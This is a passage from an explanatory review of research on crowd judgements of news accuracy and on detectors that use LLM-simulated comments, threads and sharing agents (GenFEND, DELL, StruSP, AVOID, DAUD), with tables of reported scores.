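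The three professional fact-checkers often disagreed. They all gave the same verdict (true, misleading, false or "can't tell") on only 49.3% of the articles, and the average correlation between their accuracy ratings was 0.62. The researchers compared their ratings with those of panels made up of equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Among participants who saw the publisher's name, the average rating of a panel of eight had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average rating. For a panel of 22, the correlation was 0.66.

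This comparison makes the panels look somewhat better than they were, because the average of three fact-checkers' ratings contains less random error than one fact-checker's rating. If the three fact-checkers' ratings had equal variance, a correlation of 0.66 with their average would correspond to about 0.57 with a single fact-checker, slightly below the 0.62 between the professionals. That is still a good result for people who spent half a minute on each article and did no research.

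A panel of 26 rated a randomly chosen true article above a randomly chosen untrue one 86% of the time. The figure was at least 90% for articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous and between 74% and 78% for the rest. Individual participants often misjudged articles, as the theorem would suggest. Limiting panels to people with more political knowledge, or with higher scores on a test of analytical thinking, roughly halved the number of people needed to match the agreement among fact-checkers. It did not significantly improve the final result, since the unrelated errors of weaker judges mostly cancel in a large enough panel.

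*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021), a second study from the same year, tested how well crowds judge a story while it is still new, and its results were less encouraging. Each day, the researchers took the most popular recent article from each of three groups of low-quality news sources: left-leaning, right-leaning and without a clear leaning. Professional fact-checkers and about 90 ordinary Americans then judged each article within 72 hours of publication. The study covered 135 articles and collected 12,883 ratings.

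Sanderson and Tucker report that simple majority rules matched the fact-checkers' most common verdict less than 63% of the time, while a single fact-checker matched the verdict of the others 72.8% of the time. Crowds limited to people with high political knowledge reached 64%. Two machine-learning methods for combining the answers reached 68%, close to the 69.4% that professional fact-checkers reached on the articles in that test.

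Several differences between the two studies could explain the gap. Allen and colleagues included articles from mainstream publishers, which Sanderson and Tucker say people judge more accurately. Many of the articles in Allen's study were also months or years old, so some raters may have remembered how a story turned out. Allen and colleagues showed people only the headline and opening, while Godel and colleagues supplied the whole article. The lower figures are probably the better guide for early detection, but even these may be too high, since the participants were asked to think about accuracy and had up to two days to answer.

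### When people see what others think

Each rater in these studies judged alone. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested what happens when people learn one another's answers. In a laboratory in Zurich, 144 students in groups of twelve answered six factual questions five times each, such as how many murders Switzerland had in 2006. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average for two of the questions, everybody's individual answers for another two, and nothing for the remaining two. The researchers paid them for accuracy, so nobody earned anything by conforming.

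People's first, private answers were collectively useful, but only when averaged in a suitable way. For example, Switzerland's true population density was 184 people per square kilometre, but a few enormous guesses pulled the ordinary average up to 2,644. The geometric mean, which limits the influence of very large numbers, was 132. Over all the questions, the geometric mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first guess in 77.1% of cases, compared with 21.3% for the ordinary average.

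When students saw other people's answers, their own answers converged, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly. An identity that the researchers use explains how both can happen. With every quantity measured as a squared distance,

collective error = average individual error − diversity

Suppose the true value is 14 and two people guess 10 and 20. Their average is 15, so the collective squared error is 1. The individual squared errors are 16 and 36, which average 26, and the diversity, the average squared distance of the guesses from 15, is 25. Suppose the two then discuss their guesses and change them to 14.5 and 15.5. The average individual error falls to 1.25 and the diversity to 0.25, but the collective error is still 1 because the average guess is still 15. Both guesses are closer to the true value, but both are now above it, so an observer who relied on their range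 would be misled. Lorenz and colleagues also found this effect, and the students became more confident as their answers converged.

Social influence does not always harm a crowd's judgement. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and concluded that the effect depends on both how centralised the influence is and how the first estimates are distributed. In the Zurich data, for example, most first guesses were too low while the ordinary average was too high, so students who moved towards the average often moved towards the truth. The collective error fell slightly under social influence, especially when the students saw only the average.

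Real platforms constantly show users other people's opinions. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, in *Social influence bias* (2013), tested the effect on a news-discussion site where users could vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly altered early ratings in an experiment covering 101,281 comments. MIT News reported that an artificial positive vote made the next person to see the comment 32% more likely to vote it up, and raised its final rating by 25% on average. Artificial negative votes also led to more negative votes, but other users more than offset these with positive ones.

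The researchers chose the comments at random, so better writing cannot explain the difference. The effect appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT or general news. People were voting on comments, not judging whether a story was true. The effect still matters for a detector that gives popular replies extra weight, because a reply with 200 likes under a political story may have received many of them because of the first few.

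Comments can also change what people believe about a story. In *The Power of the Crowd* (2025), Stöckel, Stöckli and colleagues tested this with more than 170,000 observations from experiments in the same three countries. Comments that corrected a false story made people consider it less accurate, but comments that wrongly "corrected" a true story also made people trust it less. The effects were small but consistent across countries. Participants seemed to respond to the comments without thinking carefully about them.

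An early denial can therefore make readers doubt a story whether or not the denial is correct. If some of those readers then post their own denials, a detector will find several sceptical replies that all stem from the first one. We don't know how often this happens, because the experiments measured belief and not posting. Since the effects on belief were small, most of the disagreement under a typical story probably has other causes.

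### Recruited panels and comment threads

Allen et al. and Godel et al. chose who would judge each article, whereas social-media users decide for themselves whether to comment. On a panel, every member answers the same question once, and the organiser hears from both believers and doubters. In a thread, most readers say nothing, some post repeatedly, and many commenters discuss something other than whether the story is true.

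Suppose 2,000 people read a true story and 90% of them believe it. If 5% of doubters reply but only 0.5% of believers do, the thread will contain 10 denials and 9 supporting replies, and readers will look almost evenly divided. Suppose another 2,000 people read a false story and half of them believe it. At the same reply rates, there will be 50 denials and 5 supporting replies. A majority vote of the replies would label both stories false. But a detector that had learned how common denials normally are could tell the stories apart, because denials make up 53% of the replies to the true story and 91% of the replies to the false one.

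A thread can therefore be useful evidence even if its replies are not a representative sample of opinion, as long as each kind of person replies at a similar rate to true and false stories. Those rates are unlikely to be stable. False rumours after the Boston Marathon bombings, for example, may have drawn lopsided support because the people who believed them were much keener to post. A detector using the reply rates from the invented example would have confidently labelled those rumours true.

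Politics is another reason rates vary. A review by Martel and colleagues, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Crowding Out Falsehoods*, reports that Democrats and Republicans are both more likely to flag the other side's content as misleading. These biases can largely cancel out on a balanced panel, but under a politician's post they do so only if both sides turn up in similar numbers. *Trust the crowd* (2026) notes a similar tendency among volunteer fact-checkers, which is a concern for systems such as X's Community Notes.

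Allen and colleagues argue that panels are also harder to manipulate, because organised groups would struggle to infiltrate a panel whose members a platform picks at random. They caution that their results may not carry over to systems in which people choose what to rate. They estimate that a ten-person panel costs roughly $0.90 per article, which is less than professional fact-checking, but a platform would still have to decide which of its millions of posts to send to a panel. It could use comment threads to choose, much as Facebook used disbelieving comments to help select articles for the study.

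### A representative jury built from survey answers

A panel of eight or ten people rarely resembles the public. t'Serstevens, Cerina and Piccillo (2024), in *Fake News Detection via Wisdom of Synthetic & Representative Crowds*, tried to correct for this by predicting how the American public as a whole would rate a post. They selected 5,513 tweets that concerned politics from 247,725 containing words related to the coronavirus pandemic. In early 2023, 2,030 Americans each rated 20 tweets on a scale from 1 ("not at all accurate") to 4 ("very accurate"). Each tweet received 7.73 ratings on average.

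The researchers then fitted a statistical model to the ratings. The model predicts a person's rating of a tweet from a sum of effects:

tweet + topic + gender + age + state + party + (topic combined with party)

The last term lets Republicans, for example, be more sceptical than Democrats about tweets on one subject and less sceptical about tweets on another. For groups with few raters, the model pulls the estimates towards the overall average so that a few unusual answers do not dominate them.

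The fitted model can predict how any persona, such as a Republican man in Ohio, would rate any of the tweets, even if nobody of that description saw it. Finally, the researchers average the predictions, weighting each persona by the number of such people in the population:

score of a tweet = Σ (number of people × predicted rating) / Σ (number of people)

Pollsters call this method multilevel regression and poststratification. Each persona is a row in a table with predicted numbers. The method doesn't generate comments or use a language model.

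Thousands of personas also add no independent judgements, because every prediction comes from the same 2,030 people, and only about eight of them rated any given tweet. The personas are also less varied than their descriptions suggest. In this model, gender, age and state shift a person's ratings of all tweets in the same direction, and the researchers found no clear evidence of any such shifts. Party was the main source of disagreement, because its effect could change with the topic.

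The researchers could assemble a different jury by changing the weights. They counted a tweet as fake news if its score was 2 or lower. One tweet complained of "rampant crime, 9% inflation", an open border and government assaults on moral decency. Democrats rated it 1.67 on average, and Republicans rated it 4.00. A Democratic jury would therefore find that anyone who shared the tweet had shared fake news, while a Republican jury would not.

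The researchers estimated who shared fake news under each definition. They inferred each Twitter user's party from the prominent accounts the user followed. Each percentage range below has an 80% probability of containing the true value, according to the model.

| Jury | Users less likely than average to share fake news | Reduction in their odds |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population | Democrats | 3.9% to 57.3% |
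| Democrats and Republicans with equal weight | Democrats | 7.7% to 73.8% |
| Republicans only | Republicans | 2.0% to 50.8% |

With a Republican jury, the Democrats' apparent advantage disappeared and Republicans gained one of similar size. The journal version, *Fake news detection via wisdom of synthetic and representative crowds* (2026), reports the same reversal. The ranges are wide, so the direction of each result is more reliable than its size.

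Giving both parties equal weight does not guarantee a neutral verdict, because an average favours whichever side judges more harshly. To check for this, t'Serstevens and colleagues instead labelled the lowest-scoring 10% of tweets under each jury as fake, and got broadly similar results.

Party clearly affected how people rated the tweets, but the ratings cannot show that Democrats and Republicans disagree about nearly everything. The correlation between the two parties' average ratings of the same tweets was −0.04, which the researchers interpret as a sign of a deep partisan divide over what is true. But the correlations were also low between men and women (0.13) and between younger and older people (0.09). With about three or four raters in each group, chance alone would keep these correlations low. Many of the tweets also mixed facts with opinions, on which there may be no correct answer.

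The method's main aim is a legitimate definition of fake news, one that the public could accept as its own. An earlier working paper on the project, *Mapping the Risk of Spreading Fake-News via Wisdom-of-the-Crowd & MrP* (2024), acknowledges that the method is less accurate than state-of-the-art detection models. A platform that adopted it would learn roughly what a representative public thinks of a tweet, but would still have to decide whether the public was likely to know if the tweet was fake news.

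## How simulated conversations are made and used in detectors

Recruited raters need hours to judge an article and comment threads take time to grow, so neither helps in a story's first minutes. Even later, replies come only from people who choose to comment, and these can be a narrow group. In *Let Silence Speak*, Nan, Sheng and colleagues (2024) had a language model guess the gender, age and education of commenters in two collections of news, then sorted the commenters into 30 types. The average article had comments from 7 types in Weibo21 and only 3 in GossipCop. Many of the guesses must be wrong, but GossipCop articles have only about eight comments each, too few to cover most of the 30 types even if every guess were right. Nan and colleagues worry that some of the best judges stay silent. For example, people with specialist knowledge may rarely comment on dubious science news.

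Several research groups have used language models to write the missing reactions to a story. In each system, a classifier learns how to use these reactions by training on stories with known verdicts. It can in principle use even comments that are usually wrong, because it does not simply count votes among the simulated users.

### Before large language models

In *Neural User Response Generator*, Qian, Gong and colleagues (2018) described an early system that used an article's text alone to predict which words its comments would probably contain, but did not produce sentences. In *Fake News Detection with Generated Comments for News Articles*, Yanagi, Orihara and colleagues (2020) generated whole comments by adapting Grover, a language model that writes fake news articles from fields such as the title, author and date. They replaced these fields with three real comments, so that the model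 learned to write a comment from the article and the other comments. They then trained a classifier on about 2,000 fake and 2,000 real articles from GossipCop.

| Input to the classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article only | 0.647 | 0.615 | 0.631 |
| Article and two real comments | 0.682 | 0.750 | 0.714 |
| With a generated comment | 0.590 | 0.790 | 0.675 |

With the generated comment, the classifier caught more fake articles but also raised more false alarms. For 100 fake and 100 real articles, its scores correspond to 75 fakes caught and 35 false alarms with two real comments, and 79 fakes caught and 55 false alarms with the generated comment. Yanagi and colleagues suggest that the system could help people search for articles that need checking, since a person would catch the false alarms.

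The generated comments were often ungrammatical, which the researchers blamed on too little training data. The generator also took real comments on the same article as input, so the experiment did not test the method on articles without comments. Large language models solved both problems because they write fluently and need only the article and a description of the imagined commenter.

### Thirty imagined readers

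Nan and colleagues' GenFEND system has 30 personas, one for each combination of two genders, five age groups and three education levels. For each persona, the system prompts a language model to act as a Twitter user of that description and write one brief, natural comment on the article. The model generates each comment without access to the others, so the result is 30 separate reactions instead of a thread.

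The program turns each of the 30 comments into a vector, then groups all 30 in three ways: by gender (two groups of 15), by age (five groups of 6) and by education (three groups of 10). The average vector of each group represents what its members had in common.

GenFEND also measures how much the groups differ. It converts each comment's vector into a set of positive numbers that add up to 1 and compares comments from different groups using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

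KL(P‖Q) = Σ P × log(P / Q)

P and Q are the two sets of numbers. The divergence is zero if they are identical and grows as they differ more. GenFEND averages the divergence over all pairs of comments from two groups. A large average between men and women, for example, means the simulated men and women wrote rather different things about the story.

Next, the program combines the groups within each division by giving each group a weight:

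weight of group p = exp(s_p · e / √d) / Σ exp(s_q · e / √d)

Here s_p is the group's average vector, e is the article's vector, d is the number of entries in each vector, and the sum runs over all groups in the division. If the scaled products for women and men were 1 and 0, their weights would be 0.73 and 0.27. The formula gives more weight to groups whose comments are closer to the article in content, which are not necessarily the groups that judge it most accurately.

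A small network then uses the article and the divergences to set the weights for gender, age and education. The classifier receives the weighted combination of comments, the article's vector and, if there are any real comments, a vector for those. In one fake story, a man fainted and died after discovering that his wife had spent about 230,000 yuan on online shopping. GenFEND gave gender a weight of 0.54, education 0.31 and age 0.15, and correctly labelled the story fake.

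To test the system, Nan and colleagues added it to several existing detectors. They trained each detector on older articles and tested it on newer ones, which is closer to real use than a random split. BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often use to classify text, took only the article as input, while dEFEND and CAS-FEND also took real comments. The table gives macro F1 scores.

| Detector | Weibo21 | Weibo21 with GenFEND | GossipCop | GossipCop with GenFEND |
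|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.7625 | 0.7926 | 0.8073 | 0.8457 |
| dEFEND | 0.7995 | 0.8102 | 0.8670 | 0.8904 |
| CAS-FEND | 0.8181 | 0.8217 | 0.9188 | 0.9250 |

On Weibo21, GenFEND helped BERT classify about 38 more of the 1,263 test articles correctly. For CAS-FEND, the strongest detector in the test, the difference was about two articles. On GossipCop, BERT gained about 42 articles out of 1,327 and CAS-FEND gained about 18. Generated comments therefore seem to help most when a detector has no real ones. They did not fully replace real comments, since BERT with GenFEND still scored below both dEFEND and CAS-FEND without GenFEND.

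Part of the gain depends on how GenFEND combines the comments. When Nan and colleagues replaced the weights within each division with a plain average, BERT's score fell to 0.7735 on Weibo21 and 0.8320 on GossipCop. The plain average kept a little over a third of the gain on Weibo21 and nearly two thirds on GossipCop. Variety among the personas also helped, with one comment from each of 30 personas working better than two each from 15 or three each from 10.

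The researchers also divided the generated comments by whether a real commenter of the same type had replied to the article. Comments from types with no real commenter ("silent" types) usually helped the detectors more than comments from types with one ("active" types). On Weibo21, for example, BERT scored 0.7925 with the silent types and 0.7825 with the active ones. The number of comments alone might explain this difference, since the average article had 23 silent types and only 7 active ones, which meant about three times as many comments from silent types.

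### Real, generated and no comments

Nan and colleagues also asked language models directly whether each article was fake, without training them on labelled examples. They used the same models that had written the generated comments, GLM-4 (a Chinese model) for Weibo21 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for GossipCop. The error counts in the table below are approximate because they are calculated from the published scores.

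| Comments in the prompt | Weibo21: macro F1 | Fakes missed (of 539) | Real articles called fake (of 724) | GossipCop: macro F1 | Fakes missed (of 483) | Real articles called fake (of 844) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6795 | 45 | 355 | 0.6029 | 320 | 105 |
| Real | 0.7597 | 35 | 270 | 0.6360 | 230 | 215 |
| Generated | 0.7403 | 170 | 145 | 0.6567 | 235 | 175 |

Generated comments raised macro F1 in both collections and beat real comments on GossipCop, but they changed the errors in opposite directions. On Weibo21, GLM-4 had labelled far too many articles fake. Generated comments more than halved these false alarms, but the model then missed almost four times as many fakes. On GossipCop, GPT-3.5 Turbo had labelled too few articles fake. With generated comments, it caught more fakes but also produced more false alarms.

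In both cases, the model had heavily favoured one verdict, and the generated comments reduced that bias. A different prompt or a stricter threshold might have achieved part of the gain without comments. Real comments on Weibo21 reduced both kinds of error, which is harder to explain by a reduced bias towards one verdict.

Two of the paper's examples show how generated comments can help or fail. One was a true report that yogurt does not improve digestion. The real comments included "Really?" and a remark that the commenter had never heard this before, and dEFEND wrongly labelled the report fake. The simulated users accepted the finding, and some promised to pay more attention to their diet. With their comments added, dEFEND labelled the report correctly.

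The other example was a false story about a British teacher in Guangzhou who supposedly rewarded good English marks with sex. The real commenters joked about it, while the simulated users were horrified and demanded that the law punish her. dEFEND classified the story as real with or without the generated comments. Nan and colleagues note that none of the simulated users questioned why someone might have published it. The simulated users believed both stories, which helped only with the true one. An improvement in a classifier's score therefore does not show whether such comments are evidence about a story.

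### Growing a thread

GenFEND's simulated readers cannot reply to one another, so none can contradict another's comment. DELL (Wan, Feng and colleagues, 2024), developed at about the same time, generates a whole tree of replies. Its personas have seven attributes: gender, age, ethnicity, education, family income, political leaning and voter registration. The program picks a value for each attribute at random, with every value equally likely. The resulting crowd is varied but, unlike the jury used by t'Serstevens and colleagues, it is not weighted to match the public.

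DELL builds the tree with three prompts. In the first, the language model is given a persona and the article and writes a comment. In the second, it is given several chains of comments and chooses the one this persona would most like to answer. In the third, it is given the chosen chain and writes a reply to the last comment. The program repeats these steps with new personas, and its settings control how often the tree branches. For most of this work, Wan and colleagues used Mistral-7B, a small open model.

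The same model then analyses the article and the replies in six ways. For the article, it identifies the emotions, the framing, any propaganda techniques, and the main people and organisations. The program looks up Wikipedia passages about them. For each linked pair of posts, the model judges whether they support or oppose each other and whether one answers the other. It also explains its answers in writing.

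DELL has a separate "expert" for each kind of analysis. It adds vectors of the model's explanations to those of the original texts, and a graph network similar to Bi-GCN then predicts from the tree whether the story is fake. Another language model, ChatGPT, receives the article and the experts' predictions and makes the final prediction. In one version it also receives each expert's level of confidence, and in another it first selects which experts to use.

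The paper's largest reported gain in macro F1, 16.8%, was in identifying propaganda techniques in machine-written text, where the score rose from 0.512 to 0.598. The gains in detecting fake news were smaller.

| System | PHEME | LLM-mis |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, a text classifier without replies | 0.779 | 0.887 |
| Best earlier system | 0.799 | 0.888 |
| DELL, best single expert | 0.810 | 0.928 |
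| DELL, experts with confidence scores | 0.820 | 0.917 |
| DELL, experts chosen for each article | 0.820 | 0.897 |

Merging the experts slightly improved the result on PHEME but worsened it on LLM-mis. Wan and colleagues also gave the generated replies to six existing detectors that use comments or reply trees. On PHEME, four of the six beat DeBERTa, which used only the article. On LLM-mis, five scored lower than DeBERTa, and the sixth scored only 0.001 higher. How a detector uses the replies apparently matters at least as much as having them.

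Wan and colleagues also tried merging only some of the experts. With confidence scores, the four experts that analyse the article reached 0.820 on PHEME, the same as all six, while the two that analyse the replies reached 0.769. When ChatGPT chose the experts on LLM-mis, the article experts scored 0.907, higher than the full system's 0.897. These results suggest that analysing the replies added little. They don't show how DELL would perform without any replies, because even the article experts use a graph network that includes them.

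In another test, Wan and colleagues gradually removed generated comments from the LLM-mis test articles, and DELL's score hardly changed. They conclude that DELL can benefit from as few as 10% of the comments, but it is equally plausible that the comments did not matter much for this dataset. The evidence that varied users help is somewhat stronger, since detectors generally did worse when all the simulated users were Republicans or all were Democrats.

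Nan and colleagues compared GenFEND with DELL on LLM-mis, using the same user attributes for both. BERT alone classified 87 of the 101 test articles correctly, while the best version of DELL got 88 right and the best combination with GenFEND got 90. These differences are too small to say which method is better.

### Learning the shape of real threads

DELL uses the same branching settings for every story, so its reply trees tend to look alike. Real trees vary more, since one post may attract fifty direct replies and another a long argument between two people. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-aware Propagation Generation with Large Language Models for Fake News Detection*, therefore trained a language model on real reply trees. Their system, StruSP, learns both where the next reply is likely to appear and what it might say.

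A language model processes text in sequence, so the program first writes each tree as a list. Each entry contains the number of the post it answers, its own number and its text. StruSP lists each tree in both breadth-first and depth-first order. Breadth-first order covers all the direct replies before moving deeper, so the harbour bridge thread becomes the source post, Ana, Ben, Elif, Chloe, Dev. Depth-first order follows each branch to its end, which gives the source post, Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev, Elif.

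During training, the program hides one entry and the model predicts it. Given the source post and Ana's and Ben's entries in depth-first order, the model should predict a reply to Ben with Chloe's words, "Nobody, I drove across ten minutes ago". In the reverse exercise, the program also shows Dev's reply, and the model must predict what he was answering. Training reduces the sum of −log P(hidden entry), where P is the probability the model gives the correct entry, so predicting the right words in the wrong place still counts as an error.

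To judge a new story, StruSP takes the replies already posted and adds 30 more, predicting each from all the replies before it. An existing detector then classifies the enlarged tree. Chen and colleagues tested this with Bi-GCN and two later graph networks, EBGCN and RAGCL. They report macro F1 averaged over five runs.

| Detector | Twitter | Twitter with StruSP | PHEME5 | PHEME5 with StruSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
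| Bi-GCN | 0.8271 | 0.8378 | 0.8028 | 0.8325 |
| EBGCN | 0.8260 | 0.8423 | 0.8072 | 0.8496 |
| RAGCL | 0.8372 | 0.8484 | 0.8211 | 0.8543 |

StruSP's gains were larger on PHEME5, which contains threads from five of the PHEME events, than on the Twitter collection. PHEME5 threads average 15 comments, so adding 30 simulated ones triples their length, while the Twitter threads already average about 52. This fits GenFEND's results, where generated comments helped most when real ones were scarce. On the Twitter collection, StruSP improved RAGCL's accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, or about three of the roughly 230 test articles.

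The two classes in PHEME5 are rumours and non-rumours, so despite the paper's title, the improvement on that dataset is in recognising unverified claims rather than false ones.

Chen and colleagues attribute StruSP's advantage to its more realistic trees. On the Twitter collection, StruSP's best version scored 0.8484, compared with 0.8255 for the best version of DELL and 0.8204 for dEFEND with GenFEND. On PHEME5, dEFEND with GenFEND scored 0.8466, close to StruSP's 0.8543 and above DELL's 0.8275. GenFEND's comments do not form a tree, so a detector can score well without a realistic tree.

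StruSP has the most information to use when a thread has already begun. For stories without any replies, *Transferring Structure Knowledge* (2024) proposes a method that doesn't simulate comments. A network trains on earlier stories with complete trees and learns hidden features of their structure. It then uses these features to help judge new stories from their content alone. This saves the work of generating comments, but a person checking the verdict has no simulated conversation to read.

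### Agents that share, check and warn

All these systems generate written replies, but most people who see a story write nothing, and many who share it add no comment. *Ahead of the Spread* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also simulates sharing. Its system, AVOID, places simulated users in a network copied from part of a real one and lets a story spread through it. Each user is an agent, meaning that a language model, here DeepSeek-V3, chooses the user's next action and keeps a record of what the user has seen.

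Simulating a network for every story would take a lot of computation, so AVOID first runs a lightweight text classifier. If p is the classifier's probability that the story is fake, its confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p. A story with p = 0.95 has a confidence of 0.95, and one with p = 0.40 has a confidence of 0.60. AVOID simulates the spread of a story only if the confidence is below a set threshold. Otherwise it uses the classifier's prediction.

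The personas come from real comments. The program groups the training articles by topic and the comments on each topic by viewpoint. It selects comments from each group that are typical of the group but differ from one another. A language model drafts a persona from these and writes a comment in its voice. If the comment differs too much from the real ones, the model revises the persona and writes another. Gu and colleagues used only training articles for this and withheld the verdicts, so the personas could not reveal them.

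Most agents are "diffusers", who can comment on a story, forward it, like it or just view it. One had the persona of a strong Trump supporter. It received a claim about a 3 a.m. spike in votes, retrieved from its memory the belief that the Russia investigation was a witch hunt, and shared the claim immediately.

A few agents are "verifiers". Gu and colleagues modelled them on the most influential 5% of users, using comments that took a clear position and supported it, for example by citing official statistics. Informative comments are rare. A filter kept 2.3% of the comments on GossipCop and 5.6% on Weibo. The paper gives 4.83% for PolitiFact, but its own counts, 8,778 out of 229,370, come to 3.83%.

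Verifiers can also use fact-checking tools and warn the network that a story may be fake. When a verifier's judgement disagrees with the known verdict on a story, a language model looks for the error in the verifier's reasoning and revises the rules the verifier will follow next time. If a verifier looks up a claim and issues a warning, it adds information from outside the story, so the resulting network contains the outcome of a fact-check as well as a prediction of how people would react.

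After the simulation, one network turns the article into a vector and another does the same for the pattern of sharing. AVOID then combines them:

combined vector = a × article vector + (1 − a) × sharing vector

The system learns to set a, a number between 0 and 1, for each story, and relies mostly on the article when a is near 1. During training, a penalty pulls the two vectors towards each other, because Gu and colleagues regard the article as more reliable and want to remove errors introduced by the simulation. Their mathematical argument treats each vector as a shared signal plus its own noise. Anything useful in the simulated reactions that was missing from the article would count as noise in this model, and the penalty could weaken it.

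Gu and colleagues compared AVOID with 14 other detectors on articles that had no real reactions. The table shows the accuracy of AVOID, the best competitor on each dataset and two familiar systems.

| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | Weibo |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.801 | 0.828 | 0.863 |
| GenFEND | 0.899 | 0.850 | 0.910 |
| Best competitor | 0.926 | 0.864 | 0.918 |
| AVOID | 0.960 | 0.882 | 0.936 |

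AVOID was the most accurate on all three. Its advantage was about five of some 148 test articles on PolitiFact and about 37 of some 2,070 on GossipCop. The accuracy scores on GossipCop look high because 77% of its articles are real, so a program that always answered "real" would score 0.769. AVOID also used the articles' pictures, but removing them made only a slight difference.

A second experiment compared AVOID with detectors that had access to the first real reactions to a story, including UPFD and PSGT, which learn from the network of users who shared it. The comparison also included L-Defense and BREAK, which, like AVOID, used no real reactions.

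| Detector | Real reactions used | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPFD | First 10% | 0.860 | 0.824 |
| UPFD | First 30% | 0.886 | 0.867 |
| PSGT | First 10% | 0.863 | 0.869 |
| PSGT | First 30% | 0.872 | 0.881 |
| L-Defense | None | 0.880 | 0.866 |
| BREAK | None | 0.872 | 0.878 |
| AVOID | None | 0.908 | 0.893 |

AVOID did better without any real reactions than the two sharing-based detectors did with the first 30% of them. But L-Defense and BREAK came close to those detectors without simulating anyone. Analysing the article well apparently helped about as much as having the first 30% of real reactions, so AVOID's better results are weaker support for simulation than they may seem.

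Accuracy fell when Gu and colleagues removed the verifiers, the personas or the penalty that aligns the two vectors. Simulating every story instead of only the uncertain ones raised accuracy by about 1.2% on PolitiFact, 0.6% on GossipCop and 0.8% on Weibo, but the language model had to generate more than three times as much text. The filter therefore seems a sensible compromise for a platform that processes many stories. These tests did not include a classifier that received the verifiers' findings without the simulated sharing, which would help show how much of the gain comes from imitating a crowd and how much from fact-checking.

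The simulated crowd can also behave very differently from a real one. One false story alleged an Obama-led coup, secret meetings in tunnels and a plot to kill Trump supporters. It spread widely in reality, but in the simulation only a handful of agents took part before it died out. Gu and colleagues explain that the agents considered the story implausible, and that DeepSeek's safety training probably also made them less likely to share it.

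### Profiles based on individual users

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Fake News Detection on Unseen Domains*, object to personas built from attributes such as age, gender and education, because two people with the same attributes may share very different news. Their system, DAUD, instead writes a profile for each real user from the articles that person has shared and the comments they have written.

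A language model starts with a draft profile of a user and predicts whether that user would repost a particular article. The program compares the prediction with what the user did. If the model predicted that the user would ignore an article they reposted, it has to identify what it overlooked and rewrite the profile. The process continues until the predictions match the user's history. Since this history is finite, a close match could partly mean that the profile was fitted to past choices, so predicting new ones is a harder test.

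DAUD then looks for articles the user has not shared that resemble those in the user's history. The model predicts which of them the user would share and writes comments in that person's style. These simulated reactions add to the record of what each user tends to like. To judge a news item, DAUD combines this record with the item's text and the real reactions to it. This may help with a new subject that has no labelled examples, but because DAUD uses real reactions, it does not solve the problem of a story that nobody has seen yet.

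Yang and colleagues trained DAUD on two of three subjects (politics, entertainment and COVID-19) and tested it on the third. For comparison, they also trained it with labelled articles from the third subject.

| Test subject | Best earlier system, new subject: F1 | DAUD, new subject: F1 | DAUD, familiar subject: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.759 | 0.780 | 0.965 |
| Entertainment | 0.717 | 0.733 | 0.891 |
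| COVID-19 | 0.706 | 0.730 | 0.923 |

DAUD beat the earlier systems on every new subject, but by only about two percentage points. Its scores there were 16 to 19 points lower than on familiar subjects. A platform that relied on the results for familiar subjects would overestimate how well the detector would work on a new one, such as the next epidemic or war.

Removing everything the language model contributed to DAUD, including article summaries, profiles and simulated reactions, lowered performance by 3.9% on politics, 4.2% on entertainment and 7.2% on COVID-19. Removing the network that looks for patterns common to all subjects lowered it more, by 8.8% to 10.3%. The simulated reactions are only one part of the language model's contribution, so removing them alone would probably lower performance by less.

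## How closely simulated crowds resemble real ones

AVOID detected fake news more accurately than competing methods, even though its simulated users barely shared a false story that had spread widely among real users. A simulated crowd can evidently help a detector without behaving like a real crowd, so a detector's accuracy is a poor measure of how realistic its simulated crowd is.

A simulated crowd can resemble a real one in four ways. Its comments may read as if people had written them. Its threads may have the branching, length and variety of real threads. Its members may hold the same range of opinions as the public. It may also react to a particular story as real people would.

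A detector has to tell one story from another, so detection depends most on the reaction to each story. Suppose denials make up 50% of the replies to false stories and 10% of the replies to true ones, and both kinds of story are equally common. A simulator that wrote 30% denials under every story would match the real average, and each comment might pass for a person's. But its denials would be equally common under true and false stories, a likelihood ratio of 1, so they would not help to judge any story. Stilted comments in threads with an unrealistic structure would be far more useful if the denials appeared mainly under the stories that real people doubt.

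### Comments that read as human

In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed 203 people pairs of conversations about the same Reddit post, one written by Reddit users and the other by a language model. Participants picked the human conversation 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They were right 66% of the time when the model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, but only 56% of the time when it was Meta's Llama 3 70B. The models had received only simple instructions to behave like Reddit users, without personas.

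The experiment tested only the wording of the comments, because the researchers copied the reply structure from the real conversation and told the model roughly how long to make each comment. The posts concerned everyday subjects such as food, sport and relationships, so the result may not apply to replies under a disputed news story.

The researchers also asked participants how they had recognised the generated conversations. Among the 58 most successful participants, many had noticed that the simulated users were too formal and polite and used little slang. About a fifth mentioned a lack of personality or too much agreement between users. Too much agreement is the most serious of these faults for a rumour detector, because it uses disagreement as one of its signals.

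Software can find differences that people miss. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) reports that classifiers distinguished replies written by nine openly available models from human replies with 70–80% accuracy. Giving the models personas or fine-tuning them (training them further on examples of the desired text) sometimes made no difference or made their replies easier to recognise. Showing them a few examples of the desired style made their replies slightly harder to recognise.

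*When Detection Fails* (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about fine-tuning. People found tweets from a fine-tuned model harder to recognise as AI-generated than tweets from the original model. The version that was hardest to detect, GPT-4o fine-tuned on a larger set of examples, lowered a strong classifier's accuracy by nearly 30 percentage points. The effect of fine-tuning therefore probably depends on the model and the amount of training text.

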